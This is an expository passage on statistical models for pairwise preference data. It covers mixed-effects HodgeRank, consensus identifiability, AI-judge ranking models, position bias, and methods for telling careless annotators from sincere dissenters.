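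Suppose the common scores put A ahead of B by 0.4, but one annotator's scores are 0.5 lower for A and 0.1 higher for B. For this annotator, B leads by 0.2. If they also have a position bias of 0.1 towards the left, their predicted preference for B is 0.1 when A is on the left and 0.3 when B is on the left.

Statisticians call this a mixed-effects model because it combines effects that everyone shares (θ) with effects that vary between people (δ and γ). Setting δ and γ to zero gives ordinary HodgeRank.

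### Whose scores are the common scores?

Suppose ten annotators compare A and B equally often, with no noise and no position bias. Eight put A above B by 0.5, and two put B above A by 1.5. HodgeRank averages these differences and gives A a lead of (8 × 0.5 − 2 × 1.5)/10 = 0.1.

The mixed-effects model can fit all ten people exactly, but it can do so in infinitely many ways. Here are three of them, where a deviation means the difference between someone's own lead for A and the common lead:

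| Common lead of A | Deviation of each of the eight | Deviation of each of the two | Sum of absolute deviations | Sum of squared deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | −1.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| −1.5 | 2 | 0 | 16 | 32 |

More labels wouldn't help, because every row predicts the same labels. *Communication-efficient integrative regression in high-dimensions* (Maity, Sun and Banerjee, 2019) describes the same problem for studies that combine several datasets. Subtracting an amount from the common value and adding it to every deviation leaves all predictions unchanged. The analyst therefore has to add a restriction, and the choice of restriction determines what the common value means.

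Xu and colleagues assume that most annotators follow the common scores exactly, so that δ^u is zero for every item, and that only a small group deviates. Only the first row of the table satisfies this. To apply the assumption without knowing who deviates, they penalize the total length of the deviations:

Σ_u ‖δ^u‖ + Σ_u |γ^u|

Here ‖δ^u‖ is the square root of the sum of an annotator's squared deviations. With two items, minimizing the total of ‖δ^u‖ across annotators is the same as minimizing the sum of absolute deviations, which gives the median lead of 0.5. Penalizing squared deviations instead would give the mean, 0.1.

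Maity and colleagues compare several such definitions. Applied to the ten annotators, four of them give:

| The common lead is the value that minimizes | Result |
|---|---|
| the sum of squared deviations | 0.1 |
| the sum of absolute deviations | 0.5 |
| the Huber loss, which stops squaring deviations beyond 0.2 | 0.45 |
| the sum of squared deviations, each capped once it exceeds 1 in size | 0.5 |

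Maity and colleagues prefer the capped version. The median is exactly right when the majority agree perfectly, but if their values differ a little, it depends on the one or two people in the middle and uses little of the other data. The capped version averages everyone near the bulk of the group and leaves out people far from it. The analyst still has to choose the cap. With a cap at 3 instead of 1, the two dissenters would count again and the result would be 0.1.

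The consensus could be either 0.1, the average, or 0.5, the majority's value. None of the ten annotators has A leading by 0.1. *PEBS* (2026), which adjusts for differences between annotators in reward-model training, makes this objection to pooled preference data, because a model trained on it fits an average rater who matches no actual person. A lead of 0.5 describes eight annotators exactly but gives the other two no influence. If those two had preferred B by 2.5 instead of 1.5, the average would have fallen to −0.1, favoring B, while the majority's value would have stayed at 0.5.

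The average makes sense if one product has to serve all ten people and the margins measure how much each of them cares. The majority's value makes more sense if the goal is to describe the typical annotator, or if the two dissenters misread the instructions. It's impossible to tell from the labels which of these applies.

The majority can also be wrong. In one of Xu and colleagues' datasets, volunteers judged which of two people in photographs was older. The common ranking placed a 46-year-old as older than a 51-year-old, while an annotator whose ranking was far from the common one ordered this pair correctly.

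### Linearized Bregman Iteration, step by step

Xu and colleagues fit the model with Linearized Bregman Iteration, an algorithm from image restoration. It starts with no personal terms and lets them in gradually:

1. Set every δ and γ to zero and compute the common scores with HodgeRank. In the example, A leads by 0.1.
2. Calculate the residual of every label, which is the label minus the model's prediction. This is 0.4 for each of the eight and −1.6 for each of the two.
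3. Add the residuals to running totals. Each annotator has a list of totals, z^u, with one entry per item. A residual of r for i over j adds r to the entry for i and subtracts r from the entry for j, after multiplication by a small step size. Another total, for γ^u, adds up the annotator's residuals in favor of the left-hand item.
4. Turn the totals into deviations by group shrinkage: δ^u = κ max(0, 1 − 1/‖z^u‖) z^u. The deviations stay at exactly zero until the length of z^u reaches 1. Beyond that, their length is κ times the excess, so with κ = 10 a length of 1.3 gives deviations of length 3. The word "group" means that all of an annotator's deviations are allowed in together. The same rule applies to γ^u.
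5. Subtract the personal terms from the labels, run HodgeRank on what is left to update the common scores, and go back to step 2.

In the example, the totals of the two dissenters grow four times as fast as those of the other eight annotators. When the dissenters' totals reach the threshold of 1, the others' totals are at 0.25. If κ is large, the dissenters' deviations then move almost at once to −2, and the common lead rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Every residual is now zero, so the totals stop growing and the other eight annotators' deviations stay at zero.

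Real labels are noisy, so the residuals never vanish. If the algorithm runs long enough, almost every annotator gets a deviation, and the model starts fitting noise. Xu and colleagues choose the stopping point by cross-validation. They divide the training labels into several parts, run the algorithm on all but one, and measure how well the estimates at each stage predict the labels they left out. They repeat this for each part and choose the stage with the lowest average error.

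An annotator's total grows with both the size of their residuals and the number of their labels. Someone who deviates by 1.6 on 10 labels reaches the threshold at the same time as someone who deviates by 0.4 on 40 labels of the same pair. On a given pair, a real deviation adds up in proportion to the number of labels, while random errors partly cancel and add up only in proportion to its square root. Annotators with large deviations and many labels therefore enter first, and their deviations are the best supported by evidence. Someone with extreme views and few labels may enter late or never, so the order of entry doesn't rank annotators by how unusual they are.

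A minority that gives most of the labels doesn't necessarily determine the consensus. Suppose the two dissenters give 50 labels each and the other eight give 10 each. HodgeRank now has B ahead by 0.61, because most of the labels come from the dissenters. But HodgeRank's residuals on a pair always add up to zero, so the two dissenters together accumulate as much residual as the other eight together. Each dissenter therefore still reaches the threshold four times as fast as each of the others, and the common lead still ends at 0.5. In this simple case, the algorithm in effect gives each annotator equal weight, however many labels they give.

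The lasso is the more familiar way to get sparse deviations. It adds the penalty on absolute deviations directly to the squared error. It finds the right people but underestimates how much they deviate. In the example, a penalty that ignores residuals up to 0.2 gives the dissenters deviations of −1.75 instead of −2 and leaves the common lead at 0.45. This is the same as the Huber result in the table above because the two methods are equivalent. Linearized Bregman Iteration largely avoids this bias if κ is large. *Sparse Recovery via Differential Inclusions* (2014) proves that, under suitable conditions and with the right stopping time, an idealized version of the algorithm finds the true nonzero terms before any false ones and estimates the true terms without bias. Linearized Bregman Iteration also produces the whole range of models, from no deviations to deviations for everyone, in one run,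 while the lasso needs a new fit for each penalty.

### When there is no clear majority

If the ten annotators split five against five, every common lead from −1.5 to 0.5 has the same sum of absolute deviations, so the penalty doesn't identify a single consensus. The algorithm still returns −0.5, a lead no annotator holds, and counts all ten as deviating. This happens because HodgeRank starts at −0.5, where all ten residuals are the same size, so the annotators all enter together and the common lead doesn't move.

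Close to an even split, a few people decide the result:

| Annotators for A and for B | HodgeRank lead of A | Lead after the minority enters |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| 5 and 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 and 6 | −0.7 | −1.5 |

When two people change sides, HodgeRank's answer changes by 0.4 and the majority's answer changes by 2. A sparse model is therefore a poor choice for a group divided into camps of similar size. If a large share of annotators enter early in a run, the group may be divided in this way.

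The three annotators of the Condorcet paradox are an extreme case. HodgeRank ties their three items, so each annotator's deviations are their own scores. These deviations account for all the within-pair disagreement, but the model has to treat the majority cycle as noise.

Even without a clear consensus, the labels can determine each person's scores. *Optimal Multitask Linear Regression and Contextual Bandits under Sparse Heterogeneity* (2023) makes this point about a similar model, in which related tasks share most of their parameters. The shared value may not be identifiable, but the results for each task hold whichever shared value we pick. In the five-against-five case, we know exactly what all ten people prefer, but we can't say which half holds the consensus view and which half deviates from it.

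### How well the model predicts new labels

Xu and colleagues tested the model on one simulated and three real datasets. They fitted it to a random 70% of the comparisons, predicted the other 30%, and repeated this 20 times. The image-quality results are for one photograph and its distorted versions, which are one of 15 such sets in the collection.

| Data | Annotators | Items | Comparisons | HodgeRank error | Mixed-effects error |
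|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 500 | 30 | 150,494 | 0.130 | 0.095 |
| Human age in photographs | 94 | 30 | 14,011 | 0.572 | 0.446 |
| Image quality | 342 in all 15 sets | 16 | 52,043 in all 15 sets | 0.514 | 0.324 |
| Attractiveness of colleges | 340 | 261 | 8,823 | 0.822 | 0.720 |

The error is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual labels, not the share of wrong predictions, which would be about 0.5 for pure guessing. With labels of +1 and −1, predicting zero for every comparison gives an error of 1. For colleges, HodgeRank reduces that error by only 18% and the mixed-effects model reduces it by 28%.

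Xu and colleagues chose the true values in the simulation, so we can calculate where the improvement comes from. The noise, which no model can predict, has a variance of 0.09. Two in five annotators have a position bias, which adds 0.016 to the error on average, and two in five have personal deviations, which add 0.024. These sum to 0.130, which is exactly HodgeRank's error. The mixed-effects model's error is 0.095, so it recovers nearly 90% of what is predictable about individual annotators. However, conditions were favorable because the data followed the model's own equation and each annotator gave between 100 and 500 labels on only 30 items.

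On the real data, the improvements are also much larger than the variation between random splits, which had a standard deviation of at most 0.016. This is good evidence that annotators differ in lasting ways, but the differences may reflect position bias rather than taste, because the comparison is between HodgeRank and the whole model, which includes position bias. In the image data, nine of the first ten people with personal deviations clicked one side almost every time. The test comparisons also come from the same annotators as the training data. For a new annotator, the model can use only the common scores.

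In the college data, cross-validation stopped the algorithm when only 7 of the 340 annotators had personal deviations. The other 333 may not have all agreed about colleges. Xu and colleagues note that some were far from the common ranking but had given too few labels to be sure that they disagreed with it.

The average annotator made 26 comparisons among 261 colleges, while one made at least 577. After the 70% split, an average annotator has about 18 training comparisons, which involve at most 36 colleges. If the pairs are random, roughly three quarters of that person's test comparisons are between two colleges they never judged in training. Personal deviations can't improve those predictions, so cross-validation is unlikely to select them. The data could support deviations for only seven people, and a larger dataset from the same 340 people could well have identified more.

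### Replacing items with features

The problem with the college data is far worse in the data that developers collect to train chatbots. Each prompt has its own responses, and an annotator usually sees a pair only once, so their deviation on that pair has to be estimated from a single label. That estimate can't be used for the next prompt, because the same responses never come up again.

The 2018 version of the model by Xu and colleagues deals with new items by describing each one with features. If φ_i is the list of features of item i, then

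θ_i = φ_i · η and δ^u_i = φ_i · ξ^u

where η contains the weights that the group gives to each feature, and ξ^u contains annotator u's departures from those weights. For a chatbot answer, the features could be length, tone and accuracy. Someone who likes short answers on one prompt would then get a prediction for the next prompt too.

Xu and colleagues tried this on film ratings from MovieLens, covering 420 people and 100 films. They turned the ratings into comparisons and described each film by 18 genres. With one weight per person for each genre, they had 7,560 personal weights to estimate, compared with 42,000 personal scores if each person had one for every film. They then held out a quarter of the films, so that every test comparison included at least one film absent from training.

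The 2018 paper also replaces the linear model with the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller models, which turn the same sum of scores and position bias into a probability. These models suit data that record only which item the annotator chose. If the predicted lead for the chosen item is 3, squared error penalizes it because the label is 1, but under the probability models it counts as a confident, correct prediction.

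This time the errors are shares of comparisons with the wrong predicted winner:

| Data | HodgeRank | Linear mixed-effects | Bradley–Terry mixed-effects | Thurstone–Mosteller mixed-effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 43.6% | 33.2% | 32.8% | 32.9% |
| Colleges | 31.1% | 26.7% | 25.6% | 26.2% |
| Image quality | 18.7% | 10.9% | 7.1% | 7.3% |

For films, nearly all of the improvement comes from the personal terms, and the choice between the three mixed-effects models hardly matters. The best of the seven methods that ignore who is choosing gets 42% of predictions wrong. With personal genre weights, a third are still wrong, probably in part because genres give little information about a film. The model treats two films with the same genres as identical, so it can't represent differences in taste that the features don't capture.

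*Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to AI-generated images, where every prompt also has new items. It compresses about 512 visual attributes, such as art style and color palette, into 50 dimensions and trains a model to score any image on them. Each user has 50 weights, made up of a shared part and a personal part.

Bai and colleagues tested the method on 631 users. Among those with 31 to 60 training comparisons, it predicted 77.1% of held-out choices, while a version with the same weights for everyone predicted 69.3%. Fitting each user's weights without a shared part did almost as well, at 76.4%. Personal weights therefore improved accuracy much more than tying them to a consensus did. Bai and colleagues expect the shared part to be most useful for people with very few comparisons.

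Unlike Xu and colleagues, they penalize the squares of the personal weights, which lets everyone deviate a little instead of a few people deviating a lot. It also makes the shared weights exactly the average of all users' weights, because the personal parts sum to zero at the best fit. For example, if eight people had a weight of 0.5 and two had −1.5, the shared weight would be near 0.1, provided the penalty were small and everyone had plenty of data.

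### Models for AI judges

Several models from 2026 address the same problem for AI annotators, usually called judges. The items are mostly chatbots rather than single responses. The same few chatbots answer many prompts, so a judge compares the same items repeatedly, and features aren't necessary.

The simplest approach gives each judge a sensitivity a_u, which multiplies the score difference in the Bradley–Terry model:

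P(judge u prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_u(θ_i − θ_j)))

A judge with high sensitivity has a strong preference even when two chatbots have close scores, while a judge with sensitivity near zero chooses almost at random. This model also needs a restriction, because doubling all the scores and halving all the sensitivities leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) therefore fixes the average logarithm of the sensitivities at zero.

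In simulations, more data narrowed the confidence intervals of a model that treated all judges alike but did not remove its error. On Chatbot Arena conversations, allowing for each judge's sensitivity raised the correlation with the human-vote ranking from 0.970 to 0.996.

*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of model to judges that report probabilities instead of plain choices. Eight judges were tested on summaries of news articles. Their fitted sensitivities correlated at 0.90 with their freedom from three-item preference cycles, a measure not used directly in fitting the model. The correlation with the judges' agreement with human ratings was lower, at 0.72, so a consistent judge often, but not always, agrees with people.

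Sensitivity describes how firmly a judge follows the common ranking. It has to be positive, so the model can't represent a judge who ranks any pair the other way. Suppose the eight-and-two example used log-odds, with eight judges favoring A by 0.5 and two favoring B by 1.5. The closest fit for the two dissenters is a sensitivity near zero, which implies almost no preference, even though their preferences are the strongest in the group.

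*Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for disagreement. Each judge's scores are the common scores times that judge's sensitivity, plus a mixture of a few disagreement patterns shared across judges. One pattern might favor technical accuracy over polish, with some judges for it and others against. This model is better suited to a group with two large camps than the sparse model of Xu and colleagues (2016), because it lets every judge deviate along the shared patterns, while the sparse model assumes that only a few annotators deviate, though in any way.

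Their common scores are the average over judges. They give the example of a programming expert and two general-purpose judges who score three answers:

| Answer | Expert | Each general-purpose judge | Average | Majority's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct but terse | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| B, polished but with a fatal bug | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| C, incomplete | −1.5 | −0.75 | −1 | −0.75 |

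The average ranks the answer with the bug first, and so would a consensus based on the majority. But both kinds of model also keep the expert's different order, which a single pooled ranking would lose, so someone who knows which judge is the expert can use it.

Adding the disagreement term to a model with only sensitivities raised the share of correctly predicted choices on three public datasets from 58% to 65%, from 70% to 76% and from 62% to 70%. The sensitivity-only model was at most one percentage point better than simple pooling. This is expected, because a positive sensitivity changes how confident a prediction is but not which item it favors, unless the common ranking also changes. On a fourth dataset, the disagreement term added only one point.

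A biased source can also easily distort an average. When Yu and colleagues added one with about as many comparisons as all the other judges together, the correlation between the new ranking and the original fell to between −0.33 and 0.62, depending on the dataset. Three of the four results were still better than those of the simpler models.

None of these models includes the position bias γ from 2016. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *OSCAR* that leaving it out makes a judge look less sensitive than it is, even when the judge sees every pair in both orders, which removes the overall advantage of being first. For example, if one answer is better by 0.5 in log-odds, an unbiased judge chooses it 62% of the time. An equally sensitive judge that picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time chooses the better answer 94% of the time when it comes first and 15% when it comes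 second, for an average of 55%.

For close pairs, the apparent sensitivity is the true sensitivity times 1 − D², where D is how often the judge picks the first answer minus how often it picks the second when the two are equally good. For this judge, D is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so its sensitivity appears to be 36% of the true value. Liu and colleagues measured the ratio of apparent to true sensitivity for 15 judges in a test on separate prompts, and the results closely matched this formula.

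Their model gives each judge a sensitivity and a position bias, along with effects for longer answers and for chatbots from the judge's own model family. On the four datasets that Yu and colleagues also used, adding position bias alone reduced the log loss of the predicted probabilities by 14% to 23%. *DIAL* (2026) combines the two approaches by correcting scores for position bias and then splitting them into consensus and disagreement. It uses human preferences to calibrate either the consensus alone or the consensus together with the disagreement patterns.

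The models differ in what they allow to vary between annotators, and so in what they call the consensus:

| Model | What varies between annotators | Consensus | Can annotators rank two items in opposite orders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-effects HodgeRank | item scores, position bias | scores of the majority without deviations | yes |
| Bai and colleagues | weights on features | average of all users' weights | yes |
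| Xu, Tan and colleagues; Qian and colleagues | sensitivity | one set of scores, influenced most by sensitive judges | no |
| Liu and colleagues | sensitivity and biases for position, length and model family | one set of scores with the biases removed | only because of length or model family |
| Yu and colleagues | sensitivity, shared patterns of disagreement | average of all judges' scores | yes |

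Calibration requires human preferences because comparisons alone can't show which judges are right. If most judges consistently prefer longer answers, every model in the table can include that preference in its consensus estimate. Adding a term for length doesn't fully solve the problem, since longer answers may really be better. Qian and colleagues conclude that, without known correct answers, nobody can distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a minority that is right.

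## How can a careless annotator be told from one with different preferences?

A personal deviation δ doesn't show why an annotator's scores differ from the common ones. A careful reader with different preferences has a deviation, and so does someone who never looks at the answers. An analyst can tell them apart by checking whether an annotator's choice changes when the two items swap sides or when a question is repeated, and whether any three of their choices form a cycle.

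### What each kind of annotator leaves in the data

Suppose five annotators label every pair in a large set of items, and the software decides at random which item goes on the left. On average, they leave these patterns:

| Annotator | Clicks on the left | Picks the same item again, same sides | Picks the same item again, sides swapped | Own triangles that are cycles | Agreement with the common ranking |
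|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the common ranking | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Always clicks left | 100% | 100% | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Reverses every answer | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Has a different ranking | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0% | anything from 0% to 100% |

The easiest careless annotator to detect is one who always clicks the left-hand item. When an annotator labels the same pair twice with the sides swapped, *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* splits the two answers exactly into position bias and preference. Choosing the left-hand item scores +1 and choosing the right-hand item scores −1. The average of the two scores measures position bias, and half the difference between them measures preference. Someone who picks A both times, with A on the left first, scores +1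 and then −1, which gives a position bias of 0 and a preference of 1. Someone who clicks left both times scores +1 twice, which gives a position bias of 1 and a preference of 0. If the question were repeated without swapping the sides, the second person would look perfectly reliable.

Repeated items can reveal random clickers, but only if there are enough repeats. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items in between. This adds little work, but 20 repeats are few for judging an individual. A random clicker would match their earlier answers on 14 or more of the 20 only about 6% of the time. However, participants in the chatbot memory study repeated just 68% of their choices, and someone with that rate would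 fall short of 14 nearly half the time, so a cut-off that catches random clickers would also remove many ordinary annotators.

An annotator's own cycles are weaker evidence of carelessness. Xu and colleagues' 2014 paper on robust ranking describes an existing check, the Transitivity Satisfaction Rate, which is the share of an annotator's triangles that contain no cycle. It works only if the annotator has labelled every pair. Someone clicking at random averages 75%, and with four items more than a third of random clickers have no cycles at all. The check also penalizes attentive annotators who have a reason for their cyclic preferences, like Tversky's employer.

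No check in the table can distinguish someone who reverses every answer from someone who sincerely holds the opposite ranking. In the age comparisons, Xu and colleagues found annotators whose rankings almost reversed the common one, and they recommend removing one of them as an "adversarial voter". Age has a correct answer, so these labels must be wrong. If the annotator thought the question was who looked younger, flipping the labels would be better than discarding them. In the college comparisons, the same pattern could be a real preference. To find out, an analyst would have to ask the annotator or include some questions with known answers.

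Consistent annotators may also interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Both people will pass any test of consistency, and their disagreement will look like a difference in taste.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used two kinds of check on people who rated how similar two chatbot answers were. Some pairs contained the same answer twice, so anyone paying attention knew the right rating. Other pairs were shown again after a long delay with the sides swapped, and every second rating was within one point of the first on a five-point scale. Different people agreed much less about similarity of meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The two measures aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest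 that people applied different standards and weren't guessing.

### Ninety-six clicks on the left

In their mixed-effects study, Xu and colleagues listed the ten annotators whose position-bias terms entered the model first in each dataset. For the image-quality comparisons of one photograph, the first three annotators on the list clicked left 96, 90 and 77 times and never clicked right. Together, the ten clicked left 621 times and right eight times.

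Xu and colleagues went back to the website and found that some annotators favored the left button because it was the default choice. People who wanted to finish quickly could accept it. The college data came from a different website, where some one-sided clickers favored the left (148 to 0) and others the right (0 to 34).

Many position-biased annotators favor one side but don't always click it. In the age data, one clicked left 90 times and right 270 times, and another clicked left 213 times and right 66 times. Xu and colleagues suggest that such people judge properly when the difference is clear and click a favorite side when they are tired or the pair is confusing. On a close pair, that habit is closer to having no preference than to cheating, and a "no preference" button would remove much of the reason for it.

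A mild bias toward one side is hard to distinguish from chance. One of the ten in the college data clicked left 253 times and right 324 times. An unbiased person would lean that far about three times in a thousand, so among 340 unbiased people we'd expect about one.

### When left-clickers look like dissenters

In the image data, nine of the first ten people to whom Xu and colleagues' model gave personal deviations tended to click on one side, although these should have been the people with the most distinctive taste.

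The form of the model makes this hard to avoid. An annotator who always clicks left gives the label +1 whatever the items are. To fit that, γ has to be 1 and the annotator's own scores for all the items have to be equal. But their own scores are θ + δ, so δ has to cancel the common scores. For example, if the common scores of A, B and C are 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the ideal fits are:

| Annotator | Own scores | δ | Length of δ | γ |
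|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the common ranking | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always clicks left | 0, 0, 0 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Clicks at random | 0, 0, 0 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Reverses every answer | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | −1, 0, 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Prefers B, then A, then C | 0, 0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

The left-clicker, the random clicker and the person who prefers B all have deviations of the same length. In the real data, Xu and colleagues found that the nine one-sided clickers were almost equally far from the common ranking because their own scores were all close to zero.

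The direction of δ is more informative than its length. If δ is close to −θ, the annotator either ignored the items or found them equally good. If it is close to −2θ, the annotator reversed the ranking. A δ that points in any other direction is better evidence of different preferences. An analyst should therefore look at each annotator's own scores and γ before calling them a dissenter.

The tenth person, annotator 133, clicked left 20 times and right 11 times. Someone with no position bias would produce a split at least this uneven about 15% of the time, so annotator 133 may be the only one of the ten who really has different preferences.

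### Limiting false accusations

Any method that tests hundreds of annotators for bias will wrongly flag some of them. In *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016) aimed for a false discovery rate of at most 10%, where the rate is the expected share of flagged annotators who have no position bias.

A technique called the knockoff filter can identify annotators with position bias. For each annotator's position-bias term, it adds an imitation that has the same correlations with the rest of the model but no effect of its own on the labels. The real and imitation terms then enter the model one by one. If an annotator is unbiased, the imitation is as likely to enter first as the real term. The number of imitations that enter before their originals therefore estimates how many real terms entered first by chance. If 30 real terms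 and three imitations have entered before their counterparts, about three of the 30 annotators are probably unbiased. The filter flags as many annotators as it can while keeping the estimated share of unbiased annotators among them at or below 10%.

In simulations with 100 unbiased annotators and 50 biased ones, the filter found 48 to 50 of the biased ones on average, and 10% to 13% of those it flagged were unbiased. On real data it gave these results:

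| Data | Annotators | Flagged | Flagged annotators who clicked only one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human age | 94 | 17 | 3 |
| Reading difficulty of texts | 346 | 6 | 2 |
| Image quality, one photograph | 342 in all 15 sets | 20 | 13 |
| Attractiveness of colleges | 340 | 36 | 18 |

Nobody knows which of these people were really biased. Three of the 36 flagged in the college data made only one, two and three comparisons respectively, too few to show a habit. A false discovery rate of 10% allows for about four mistakes among the 36 but doesn't identify them, so it is a poor basis for withholding an individual's pay.

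The filter also uses agreement with the majority as evidence. Two annotators in the reading data each clicked left all six times. The filter flagged the one who agreed with the common ranking on three of the six pairs and cleared the one who agreed on five. Xu and colleagues present this as an advantage over a simple limit on the share of left clicks, and it is one when most people agree on the answer. But this version of the model has no δ, so it can explain a lasting disagreement only as position bias or noise. A sincere dissenter whose favorites happened to be on the left can therefore look biased. The filter flagged annotator 133, the possible dissenter, who had 20 left clicks and 11 right.

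The mixed-effects model can therefore misclassify position bias as taste, and the model without δ can make the opposite error. Collecting some pairs in both orders avoids both errors.

Xu and colleagues can keep the annotators they flag. They estimate each one's γ, subtract it from that annotator's labels and fit the scores again. In the age data, this reordered some closely ranked faces, bringing them nearer to the order of their true ages. The correction keeps whatever preferences a mildly biased annotator's labels contain. If an annotator always clicks left, it leaves only zeros, which count as ties and draw all the scores slightly closer together.

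### Looking for bad labels in the cycles

An analyst can also look for bad labels instead of bad annotators. The 2014 method of Xu and colleagues, which gives suspected errors their own correction terms γ, finds them by searching the cyclic part of the labels:

minimize ½‖P(y − γ)‖² + λ Σ|γ|

Here P is the projection onto the cyclic part, which removes everything a ranking can explain, and λ sets how large a misfit must be before the method corrects a label. HodgeRank then computes the scores from the corrected labels. Because the method works with individual labels, its cyclic part includes opposite votes on the same pair.

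Xu and colleagues tested this on 16 items by reversing some of the labels at random. The accuracy figure is the chance that the method ranks a reversed label as more suspicious than a correct one:

| Share of labels reversed | Accuracy with 1,000 labels | Accuracy with 5,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| 40% | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| 45% | 78.2% | 93.3% |
| 50% | 50.3% | 50.1% |

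More labels help as long as fewer than half of them are wrong. When half are wrong, the labels are random, so no method can do better than guessing.

The method can't detect an error that fits a ranking, because P removes it. Suppose A, B, C and D have scores of 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, and each margin equals the difference in scores. If a formatting fault makes A look worse and lowers its margin against every other item by 0.3, A loses to B by 0.1, beats C by 0.1 and beats D by 0.3. These margins also match a set of scores perfectly, with B first. The ranking share is still 100% and there are no cycles to search, although half the margins and the winner are wrong.

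Careless clicking can also go undetected. If the software always puts the alphabetically earlier item on the left, annotators who always click left produce a perfectly consistent ranking, ABCD.

The opposite mistake is to treat sincere votes as errors. For labels of +1 and −1, Xu and colleagues suggest that λ can be 1. Suppose 60 people prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A. The fitted lead for A is then 1/3, so the 60 votes for A are 2/3 away from it and the 40 votes for B are 4/3 away. The method marks all 40 as outliers because their distance exceeds λ. Dropping them, as Xu and colleagues do in one version, turns a 60–40 split into unanimous support for A.

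### How much of the disagreement is sincere?

If most dissenting votes were mistakes, dropping them would do little harm. Zhang and colleagues read disputed pairs of chatbot answers and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories in four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt has several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
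| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or nonsense in an answer | 14% | 24% |

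Only the last category involves something an annotator could have missed. One MultiPref prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53, and a careful person could prefer either.

But all ten categories describe the answers rather than the annotator. Someone who clicks at random will often disagree with the others, and a reader looking for a cause will usually find that the two answers differ in length or format. To rule out coincidence, researchers would have to show that such differences are more common on disputed pairs than on pairs where everyone agrees. The categories also leave room for judgment. When three of the researchers sorted the same 50 pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappas of 0.59 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement).

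Another approach is to test whether disagreement depends on who the annotators are, since random clicking wouldn't. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people rate how harmful 150 prompts were. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while those who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones. This shows that some of the disagreement is systematic, but personal traits explained only about 2% of the variance in ratings, or 7% with their interactions, compared with 27% for features of the prompts.

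Some annotators are neither careless nor settled in their preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given an identical exchange two ratings at least 15 points apart. By their reading, 25 came from people with no real opinion, often about greetings, and 14 from people who had weighed different considerations each time. Four looked like a failure to do the task properly, and one reflected a real but unsettled view. If these cases are typical, most people who contradict themselves are trying to answer, and attention checks won't catch them.

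### What a filter on inconsistent raters changes

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested how removing the inconsistent raters affects majority verdicts in PluriHarms. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme and across random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio of the two near 1 means the person's ratings are no more alike within a theme than at random. They split the raters at the median ratio, repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt, and called a prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50 on a 0–100 scale.

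The main text reports that 18.6% of verdicts flipped, but this figure seems to combine two experiments. In the appendix, compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half flipped it on 11 prompts. Together that is 28 prompts, or 18.7%. The effect of keeping only the consistent annotators is probably 11%.

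Even 11% is a large change, but Li and colleagues chose the prompts to provoke disagreement. They aimed for 64% of the prompts to be in the middle of the range from harmless to harmful, where a small shift in the ratings can change the verdict. The effect would probably be smaller on ordinary prompts.

A bigger problem is that the ratio reflects real distinctions between prompts as well as inconsistency. Suppose a theme contains five prompts, ranging from a harmless question about privacy to a dangerous request. One rater gives all five an 80 and gets a ratio of 0, which counts as perfectly consistent. Another gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If the second rater's other ratings are equally spread out, the ratio is about 1, which counts as random, even though this rater may have read the prompts more carefully. The consistent half gave higher harm ratings on average, so the filter may favor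 people who condemn whole topics over people who make distinctions within them. Repeated prompts would help separate inconsistency from real distinctions, but PluriHarms has none.

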